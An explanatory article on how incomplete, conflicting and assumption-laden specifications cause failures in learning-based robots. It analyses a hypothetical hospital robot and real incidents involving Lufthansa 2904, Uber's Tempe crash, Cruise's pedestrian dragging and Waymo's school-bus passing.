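# Incomplete Specifications and Unanticipated Situations in Learning-Based Robots

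## Requirements, specifications and learned behaviour

A learning-based robot has at least one *learned component*, a part that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A driverless taxi uses learned components to find pedestrians in its camera images, and a household robot uses them to recognise the things it has to pick up. These robots work in streets, homes and hospitals, where their makers cannot list everything the robot will meet or everything it should do. The makers therefore write an *incomplete specification*, one that does not specify the right behaviour, or gets it wrong, in some situation that the robot can meet.

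The study of how specifications go wrong is older than learning-based robots. It is part of requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for and what it must do to serve that purpose.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, and their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". They distinguished three sorts of statement:

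- A *requirement* (R) is a statement of what should be true in the world when the machine is in use.
- A *domain assumption* (D) is something that engineers take to be true of the surroundings whatever the machine does, such as "the floor is dry".
- A *specification* (S) is a statement of what the machine, or one of its parts, must do so that the requirements hold.

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for a software course, uses grammatical mood to distinguish domain assumptions from requirements and specifications. Domain assumptions are in the indicative mood because they describe the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. Requirements and specifications are in the optative mood, which expresses wishes. Engineers can implement a specification directly, unlike a requirement.

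Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the relation between the three as

D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ stands for "guarantee", meaning that R is true in every situation where D is true and the machine behaves according to S. The formula does not cover situations where D is false, so in those situations a machine can follow a correct S and still violate R.

Engineers need D because software has no direct contact with the world. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives the example of a building that only authorised people should enter. A computer can't detect whether someone is authorised, but it can check a password. The specification "unlock the door for a valid password" meets the requirement as long as authorised people keep their passwords to themselves. They may well do so in an office, but in a care home, where residents forget their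 passwords and share them, the same software fails to meet the requirement.

### A hospital delivery robot

Take an invented example, a robot that carries medicines and laboratory samples between hospital wards. Its makers write:

- R: the robot never runs into a person.
- S: the robot stops when its detector reports a person within 2.5 metres.
- D: the detector reports everyone who is there, and the floor gives normal grip.

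Suppose someone is standing in the corridor ahead. The detector reports everyone there, so it reports this person by the time the robot is 2.5 metres away. The robot follows S, so its controller cuts the motor and applies the brakes. The floor gives normal grip, and 2.5 metres is enough braking distance on a dry floor, so the robot stops before it reaches the person and R holds.

Suppose a patient has fainted and is lying on the floor. The detector works well for people who stand, walk or sit, but it does not report this patient, so the controller does not brake and the robot drives into the patient. On another day, the corridor floor is wet from mopping. The detector reports a nurse at 2.5 metres and the controller brakes at once, but the robot slides into the nurse. The controller followed S both times, so no test of the controller against S would have found a fault.

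Writing out the steps of the argument also exposes assumptions that the makers never wrote down. If a visitor walks out of a doorway one metre ahead, the robot has only one metre in which to brake, however good its detector and the floor's grip. The argument therefore also needs an assumption about how people enter corridors.

A real accident followed this pattern at Warsaw in 1993. Kästner (2025) describes the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 in the chapter *Gathering Requirements* of *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on software with learned components, although the aircraft's software involved no machine learning. The requirement was that the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, must not engage in the air. Since software cannot sense "in the air", the designers chose two signs of being on the ground: a load of at least 6.3 tons on each landing gear, or wheels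 turning faster than 72 knots. The software blocked the reversers unless it detected one of these signs. The wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway and the wind kept the load off one landing gear, so the reversers stayed locked for several seconds after touchdown. The aircraft overran the runway, and two people died.

Kästner considers the requirement good and the program correct, and blames only the assumption. This is a little generous to the requirement, because a rule that only forbids reverse thrust in the air does not ensure that pilots have it on the ground, where these pilots lacked it. Still, the false assumption caused the failure, and Kästner judges false assumptions to be a much more pressing problem in practice than programming mistakes, even though most testing tools look for the latter.

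### When examples replace the written rule

So far the hospital robot's detector has appeared only in D. That is reasonable for the braking controller, which has to accept the detector's reports as given. For the team that builds the detector, however, "report everyone who is there" is the task rather than an assumption. The team needs a specification in terms of what the detector receives, but a camera delivers only grids of brightness and colour values, and nobody knows how to write down which of these grids contain a person. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes the same difficulty with specifying that an image contains a car.

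Machine learning offers a way around this problem. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, railway and car industries, describes the usual procedure, supervised learning. Developers collect inputs x, here camera images, and label each with the right answer u, here "person" or "no person". An algorithm then adjusts the internal numbers θ of a function h to bring its outputs h(x; θ) as close as it can to the answers u. The function with its final numbers is the trained model, which is used as the detector.

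The *training set* is the collection of labelled examples the algorithm uses to set the model's numbers. The *test set* is a separate collection that the team keeps out of training and uses to measure how often the finished model is right. *Generalisation* is the model's success on inputs that were not in the training set.

The labelled examples take the place of the written specification that other parts of the robot have. Kästner compares a function that computes tax deductions, whose documentation can refer to the tax code, with a function whose documentation reads "Return the text spoken within the audio file." A programmer can check the tax function against the tax code, but no text defines the correct outputs of the transcription function, so developers can only judge whether it works well enough for its use. Kästner writes that engineers turn to machine learning "precisely because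 we do not know how to specify" such functions.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, likewise hold that data specify the behaviour of a learned component. The National Academies add that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Between the examples, safety depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, this is another domain assumption, and some learning algorithms have trouble satisfying it.

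Training data also constrain a model less strictly than a written specification constrains a program. A program that contradicts its specification has a bug, and a programmer can usually find the line and correct it. A neural network, the most common type of model in robot vision, can still give wrong answers on some of its training examples after training, as Rueß and Burton point out. Delseny and colleagues trace the errors of trained models to three sources. The chosen family of functions may contain none close enough to the correct one, the training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, and the training algorithm may stop short of the best parameter values that the data allow.

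The trained model also behaves in ways that nobody specified. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It learned this cue from the photographs, where snow helped it get the right answers. In the same way, the hospital robot's detector could come to depend on an upright outline if nearly everyone in its training images is standing. This would not lower its score on a test set from the same corridors, and might even raise it, but the detector would miss the patient on the floor.

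According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), models can behave inconsistently in use, and differently from one training run to the next, even after developers have dealt with poorly chosen data and badly framed tasks. This suggests that several different models can fit the same set of examples, and that which one the robot gets depends on chance.

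Training data carry unstated domain assumptions too. Kästner's running example is a smartwatch that calls for help when its wearer falls. If the training data all come from one network of senior homes, the model depends on the assumption that falls elsewhere produce similar sensor readings, even if its developers never wrote that down or thought of it. A plush carpet in a private home may be enough to make the assumption false.

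*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes a return to the old order, with test data as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification. It presents this as an ideal and reports that current models lack both specifications. The proposal is useful because it makes a team choose its test data deliberately. But the hospital robot's requirement is about collisions, which also depend on its brakes and the floor, and a set of labelled images covers neither. At best, the test set expresses part of S for the detector.

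Ashmore, in *The importance of intent*, suggests keeping the written intention alongside the data, and again uses the rule about thrust reversers as an example. By considering what the rule is for, a team can identify particular cases, such as a broken weight sensor, a crosswind landing or a wet runway. The team can then check how the training data represent each case and how the tests cover it. A hospital team that started from "never runs into a person" might identify the case of the fainted patient this way, but only if someone thought of fainting.

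People disagree about how much of this is new. Kästner points out that complete, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers have long coped with vague ones by talking to each other and testing a lot. That is true, but a programmer who reads "stop for people" understands without being told that this includes a person who has fainted. A training algorithm has no such understanding of the purpose, so the robot's behaviour in cases the examples leave open depends on whichever pattern happens to fit the examples.

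### Specification gaps and model errors

After a collision, a robot's makers need to know what to repair. An incomplete specification is only one possible fault, and the term "incompleteness" stops being useful if it covers every failure.

| Fault | What is the matter | In the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | It works in the situations its authors had in mind, but leaves the right behaviour open or gets it wrong in some other situation the robot can meet | The robot brakes at 2.5 metres on every floor, which is too late on a wet one |
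| Wrong specification | It produces the wrong behaviour even in the ordinary situations its authors had in mind | A slip of the decimal point turns 2.5 metres into 0.25 |
| Ambiguous specification | Competent readers can take it in different ways, with different results | One engineer measures the 2.5 metres from the camera, another from the front bumper |
| Model error | The specification is clear and covers the case, but the trained model violates it | The detector misses a nurse who stands upright in good light two metres ahead |

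More training data or a better network may fix a model error, but will not correct a misplaced decimal point. Nor will they reliably close a gap in the specification until someone has noticed it and decided what the robot should do in that case.

The failure to detect the patient on the floor is harder to categorise. If the detector's specification includes the line "report people in any posture", the failure is a model error. If it has no such line, and neither the training images nor the labelling instructions include anyone lying down, the failure comes from a specification gap. The collision is the same in both cases, so they can be distinguished only by checking the documents. Where the data are the only specification, the distinction nearly disappears, because there is nothing for the detector's output to contradict when an input is unlike any of the examples. A workable test is whether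 someone could have derived the right output from the documents before the accident.

Bennaceur and colleagues build this kind of diagnosis into development. They ran a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a rule-based braking controller through many variations of a street crossing. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. For each failure, developers are to determine whether D is incomplete, R is vague or unrealistic, or S is not enough to ensure R. They can then retrain the model or change the controller, restate the requirement, or state the assumption explicitly.

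The choice of repair depends partly on what people will accept. A developer could make D true again by assuming that no children cross the road, but nobody would want that car in a town. Bennaceur and colleagues took the failures in extreme fog, by contrast, as a sign that the developers had not defined the limits of the system's use clearly enough. Those limits are its *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and light, in which its makers intend it to operate.

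## Situations the specification leaves out

An *omission* is a situation that a robot can encounter but that its specification does not cover, such as the wet corridor in the hospital example.

When a robot enters such a situation, its software keeps computing outputs from rules and training examples that its makers chose with other situations in mind. People who read the specification can easily miss the gap, and sometimes only an accident reveals it. Records of two crashes in the United States are detailed enough to check how well the definition fits real failures.

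### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a point without a crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings.

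Uber's software put every object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted where the object would go. For this it used a goal typical of the class (a vehicle, for instance, normally travels along its lane) and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Three rules mattered in Tempe:

- When an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history.
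- An object in the class "other" had no goal. The software treated it as standing still, and as no obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured movement, as long as it continually detected the person and classified them as a pedestrian.

The table shows how the software classified the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph. The first detection came from radar and the later ones from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

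| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
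| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software did not predict that the woman would enter the car's path until its last prediction. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving sideways. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

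The software registered an emergency only at this point. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a sharper onset of braking than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second so that it could check that the hazard was real and the employee could take over, although no alert told her to. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

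According to the NTSB's report, the software could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk if it steadily classified that person as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one. It might have made a different prediction for a person without a bicycle on the same stretch of road. Press reports simplified this to say that the system did not consider jaywalkers, and one sentence of the NTSB's report says much the same.

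Several partial omissions therefore combined in Tempe. The software had no crossing goal for people away from crosswalks, no good way to handle an object whose class kept changing, and no provision for braking hard just to make a collision less severe. Each gap had a safeguard, but all three safeguards failed within six seconds. Measured movement could have substituted for the missing goal, a stable class would have preserved the object's history, and the employee was there to brake in an emergency.

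This suggests widening the definition slightly. A specification also leaves out a situation if it covers that situation only under some condition, here a steady classification, and does not adequately handle the case where the condition fails.

The crash can be put down to a model error, since the perception software made wrong classifications, but it also involved a doubtful domain assumption. The prediction rules worked well only if an object kept its class. Uber expected wrong classifications and had built in the one-second braking delay because of them, so it had good reason to doubt this assumption.

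Uber also assumed that the employee would watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had evidence against this assumption too. In the eleven months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, although it seldom checked the video from inside the cars. In autumn 2017, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

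When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road at any point. In an emergency it braked immediately, even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber put a second person back in each car, tested at no more than 25 mph, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Before the crash, Uber had disabled that system whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

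Uber also ran a simulation, using its September 2018 software. That version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several things at once, so the result does not show whether any single change would have been enough.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The second crash involved an empty driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) used both to assemble a second-by-second account in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

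On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. She crossed that lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

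The Cruise car's software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide, so it did not slow the car down. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. By then the software was no longer tracking her steadily. It detected "occupied space" ahead, which it treated as a possible pedestrian, and sent the command to brake a quarter of a second before impact. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

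The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone on for 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software treated this as a fault and stopped the car. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, a part of the software called the Collision Detection Subsystem chose between pulling over out of traffic and staying put. The choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The subsystem took this impact for a side collision and ordered the car to pull over. In the terms of Zave and Jackson's scheme, the reasoning behind the rule must have been roughly this:

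- R: after a collision, the car does no further harm.
- S: after a minor side collision, the car pulls over out of traffic.
- D: after a minor side collision, nobody is under the car.

The rule had a safety purpose, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The assumption is true of most scrapes between two cars, but it was false in San Francisco. Because of the misclassification, the car applied the rule to a frontal collision, and it had no other check to keep it from moving.

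The car would probably have stayed where it was if the classification had been right, so this is arguably a model error as well. However, a better rule could have used other information the software had. The software had just braked for something it presumed to be a pedestrian, but it did not use that presumption when deciding to move. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported from Exponent's analysis that most of the woman's body was out of the lidar's view. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the training data contained no images of legs sticking out from under a vehicle, which would be an omission in the data in addition to the one in the rule.

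The car could also have waited for *remote assistance*, advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer the vehicle. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for them, and says no car should move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath.

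Cruise said these manoeuvres were meant to minimise both safety risks and "other disruption". Koopman suspects that months of complaints about stalled robotaxis blocking the streets had encouraged the immediate pullover. That would make it partly a case of conflicting requirements, but the published part of the investigation does not give Cruise's reasons. According to Cruise's own summary of the findings, the car was already in the outermost lane, so pulling over was not useful, but an error in its map hid this.

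Nobody at Cruise seems to have believed that a car should drive off with a person beneath it. Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, writes that someone at Cruise's meeting with the federal road safety regulator the next morning said moving is "the last thing you would want to do" with a pedestrian underneath. Attendees disagree about who said it, but they remember both sides agreeing. The right behaviour was obvious to anyone who considered the question, so the omission did not result from an unresolved dispute about what the car should do.

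Cruise's specification covered collisions and distinguished them by place, severity and the road users involved, but it did not consider whether a person was under the car. This kind of omission is harder to find than a missing type of event, because a reviewer who looks up "collision" will find a rule.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023, recall 23E-086) describes the defect as pulling over when this "is not the desired post-collision response", for example after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise wrote that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

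The recall dealt only with what the car did after the impact, not with the lack of any provision for collisions between other road users or the acceleration towards a person in a crosswalk. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had begun its investigation by asking more broadly whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed the investigation after the recall, by which time Cruise had gone out of business.

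### Unforeseen or unforeseeable

A situation is *unforeseen* if the people responsible for a robot did not think of it, and *unforeseeable* if they could not have thought of it with the knowledge and methods available to them. After an accident, the company has an interest in calling the situation unforeseeable, while critics who know what happened may be too quick to say that anyone could have predicted it. What people knew or could have found out before the accident is therefore better evidence than anyone's impression afterwards.

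This evidence is plentiful for Tempe. In Uber's training course, operators practised with motorised dummies representing jaywalking pedestrians. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers while the software was driving. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The city had put up signs on the median, close to where the woman crossed, forbidding pedestrians to cross there. The NTSB concluded that crossings away from crosswalks "should be an anticipated safety risk" in any urban test.

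At least the people who trained the operators had foreseen the situation. Uber still did not add a crossing goal to the software, perhaps because it counted on the operators to deal with jaywalkers. The effect of the changing classes may not have occurred to anyone at Uber, but it was foreseeable. The car recorded each change of class and each prediction, so engineers could have searched the recordings of earlier drives for objects that lost their history when their class changed.

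The San Francisco case is more contested. According to Carrier Management, Exponent held that the car could not have predicted the Nissan's collision with the woman. Cruise employees said in a planning meeting that nobody could reasonably expect another car to hit a pedestrian and send her into their lane. One later called the idea that the car should have braked in anticipation an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that pedestrians "being hit and thrown into other lanes is quite foreseeable", but he cites no accident statistics.

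Exponent's findings help to decide between them. They include the predicted paths that were consistent with a collision, and Koopman quotes Exponent's admission that the car contributed to the accident by failing to anticipate that the woman would return to its lane. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. These are reasons to discount Exponent's conclusions in Cruise's favour, but hardly its findings against Cruise.

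Much of the disagreement comes from how much detail each side includes when describing the situation. In the detailed version, a woman crosses against the light and stops for oncoming traffic, a driver who does not brake hits her and throws her into the next lane, and a driverless car runs over her and mistakes this for a side collision. Each added detail makes the story less likely, and no team would have had it on a list. "After a collision, a person is under the car" is a far more ordinary entry, and it also covers a cyclist who falls in front of the car and a child who runs out after a ball. Cruise's engineers could have written the missing check without foreseeing how the person would get there. The "insane hypothetical" concerned only whether the car should have expected the Nissan to hit the woman, so even someone who accepts the phrase can't use it to excuse the pullover.

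The makers of the hospital robot could not predict which patient would faint in which corridor, but hospitals keep records of patients' falls. If the makers never asked for these records, a patient lying on the floor was a situation they could have foreseen but did not.

A rare situation can also be foreseeable. After the crash, Cruise spent three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations, and estimated that the same fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then the company's cars had driven more than 5 million miles, according to Luu's notes. Statisticians commonly count road deaths per 100 million miles, as Koopman points out, so the estimated rate is not negligible by road safety standards. Driving data and simulation were also available before the crash, but Cruise learned from the crash what to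 look for. It is hard to say how much longer the search would have taken without that knowledge.

The most direct evidence of whether Cruise foresaw the situation would be its hazard log, if it kept one. A hazard log lists the dangers that engineers have identified, with a decision on each. An entry about people under the car would prove that someone had foreseen the situation and that the company had either accepted the risk or not yet dealt with it. If there was no such entry, the next step would be to give the design documents from before the crash to analysts who had never heard of the crash, and see whether they found the danger by ordinary methods. The published investigation did not cover Cruise's risk analysis, and Koopman notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the company had tracked and accepted the risk or had never tracked it. On the present evidence, the situation was foreseeable,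 but it is not known whether anyone at Cruise foresaw it.

### Omissions as management failures

Some investigators focus less on the missing rules than on the companies that left them out. The NTSB treats gaps in Uber's software as normal for a system under development, but criticises Uber for not managing the risk from gaps it should have expected. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations had no previous experience in that role. Its managers removed three safeguards: Volvo's emergency braking, the second crew member and, in effect, supervision of the remaining one. The NTSB attributed all of its criticisms of Uber in the probable cause to an inadequate safety culture.

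This argument is strong. If nobody can complete the list of situations, as a later section argues, a company cannot promise a specification without omissions, but it can still have a second safeguard ready for when an omission turns up. The argument also explains how a danger could appear in Uber's training course but not in its prediction rules, since the company had no safety department responsible for connecting them.

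The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed the way Cruise reported the crash on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not examine the safety of the cars. Koopman accepts the firm's findings but argues that the car and its operating procedures also needed fundamental changes. He also criticises the decision to run the cars without a safety driver, who could have prevented the dragging.

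The clearest management failure came the day after the crash. By that morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Luu records that at a meeting shortly after noon, the safety and engineering teams raised the question of grounding the fleet until the software was fixed, and the chief executive and chief operating officer refused. The cars kept running in California for three weeks, with the danger known, until the state suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere two days later.

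Better management alone would not have supplied the missing rules. A safety manager at Cruise could have grounded the fleet or kept drivers in the cars, but an engineer would still have had to decide how a car determines whether anyone is underneath it, and what it does when it cannot tell. Uber changed both its organisation and its software after Tempe. It needed both changes because new prediction rules would not have made the operator look up, and the old rules could still have failed once Uber removed even an attentive operator from the car.

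## Requirements that conflict

Two requirements *conflict* in a situation where the robot cannot meet both. Each may be sound on its own, so engineers who review them one at a time may miss the conflict. If nobody has decided which requirement takes priority, the specification does not determine what the robot should do in that situation.

Koopman suspected that a conflict of this sort led Cruise to make its cars pull over after collisions, but Cruise's reasons are not public. A better documented case involves Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past while the buses were still signalling traffic to stop.

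### Two rules at a school bus

An American school bus that is picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. Waymo wanted its cars to do this. It had also designed them to avoid holding up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. Waymo described both aims in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer reports a defect to the regulator. Waymo has not published the rules themselves, but in simplified form they amount to this:

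- Rule 1: while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, stay stopped.
- Rule 2: if the car is holding up a priority vehicle, move out of its way.

Both make sense, since a robotaxi that blocks a bus delays everyone on board. The table shows what they require of a car stopped near a school bus.

| Bus signals on? | Car in a priority vehicle's way? | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
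| No | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Yes | No | Stay | Does not apply |
| No | Yes | Does not apply | Move |
| Yes | Yes | Stay | Move |

The rules conflict only in the last row. They are compatible as long as no priority vehicle needs the car to move while the signals are on. This domain assumption is nearly always true for the school bus itself, because a driver who is letting children on is not trying to drive off. Engineers can check rules for contradictions mathematically, as a later section explains, but a check that included this assumption would miss the conflict.

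The assumption can fail in two ways. An ambulance might come up behind the waiting car and need it to move, or the car's software might wrongly calculate that the bus driver wants to move. In the second case there is no actual conflict, because the car could meet both requirements by standing still. But the software acts on its calculation, so the case still falls in the last row.

### The release of August 2025

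Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 reached most of its cars in mid-September. It changed the method for predicting what other road users intended to do. In an encounter with a school bus, the faulty behaviour then developed as follows:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus.
2. The software predicted what the bus and the other vehicles intended to do.
3. From these predictions, it determined that the car might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle.
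4. It drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo told NHTSA that the features for keeping clear of priority vehicles were older than this release, but that the behaviour appeared only with it. The conflict therefore existed before the release. With the earlier prediction method, the software evidently did not get into the situation in the last row of the table at school buses, so nobody saw which rule it would follow there.

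A test of the prediction component alone would probably have missed the problem, because neither rule belongs to that component and the new method could even have been more accurate on average. To find the fault, Waymo would have had to test the complete software at a stopped school bus. The same risk arises whenever a robot's makers retrain or replace a learned component, because the rest of the robot may depend on behavior of the old component that nobody documented.

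The first event that Waymo traced to this behaviour was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and drove around the front of it and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. It is unclear whether these were the same event. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation, which it described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

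Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company installed new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In early December, its safety board decided to file a recall after reviewing how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

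The fix prioritised staying stopped for the bus over moving out of another vehicle's way. Waymo's description implies that the old software had sometimes ranked them in the opposite order. Only the requirements left the right behaviour open, because a program always does something when two of its rules conflict. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Waymo chose the old ranking or whether it resulted from how engineers had built the two features.

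Waymo mentioned other improvements around school buses but did not say that it had corrected the predictions. If it did not, the software may still calculate that the car is in a bus's way, but the car should now stand still.

### Incidents after the fix

The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November 2025. In one, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. It also reported that five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software. The update took twelve days to reach every car, so some of the cars in those five incidents may still have been running the old version.

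The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pickup and drop-off times. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

An incident on 12 January 2026 differed from those in the recall report. The fullest description is in the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus.

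The stationary Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The driver behind the Waymo car followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

This account shows no sign of the conflict from the recall. The car stopped, as rule 1 requires, and did not move until a human agent falsely told it that there was no bus with active signals. Given that answer, rule 1 no longer applied, so even a perfect ranking of the two rules would not have helped.

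In Zave and Jackson's terms, the design relied on the domain assumption that remote agents answer correctly. Cruise's remote staff connected too late to prevent the dragging in San Francisco. In Austin, the agent answered while the car was still waiting, and the incorrect answer caused the violation.

The wording of the question may have contributed, because it covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. An agent who either failed to recognise the bus or overlooked the lights would answer "No". The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause, what the agent could see, or why the car needed the agent's answer.

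If the agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits longer than it has to, but a wrong "No" sends it past a bus that is loading children. This is a reason to require more evidence for driving on than for stopping. Waymo could, for example, require a second agent to confirm a "No", or keep the car still for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm. Either measure would make more cars wait in traffic unnecessarily.

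On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix, and that the agency still has to determine what caused them.

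This finding is serious, but it does not show that the fix failed to settle the conflict. The count covers about three months of school before the fix and about nine after it, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the monthly rate had halved. As Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, the actual rate is unknown because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential.

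The later incidents may also have several causes. In the 12 January incident, a person gave a wrong answer. Others could come from a missed stop arm, a remnant of the old conflict, or something nobody has identified yet. Waymo's engineers noticed the original fault when the number of cars passing buses rose, which suggests that some cars had already passed buses before the August release, for other reasons.

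Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

The absence of citations is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one, and schools were closed for much of the summer. If the incidents stopped in March, four months after the recall fix, later software changes probably contributed.

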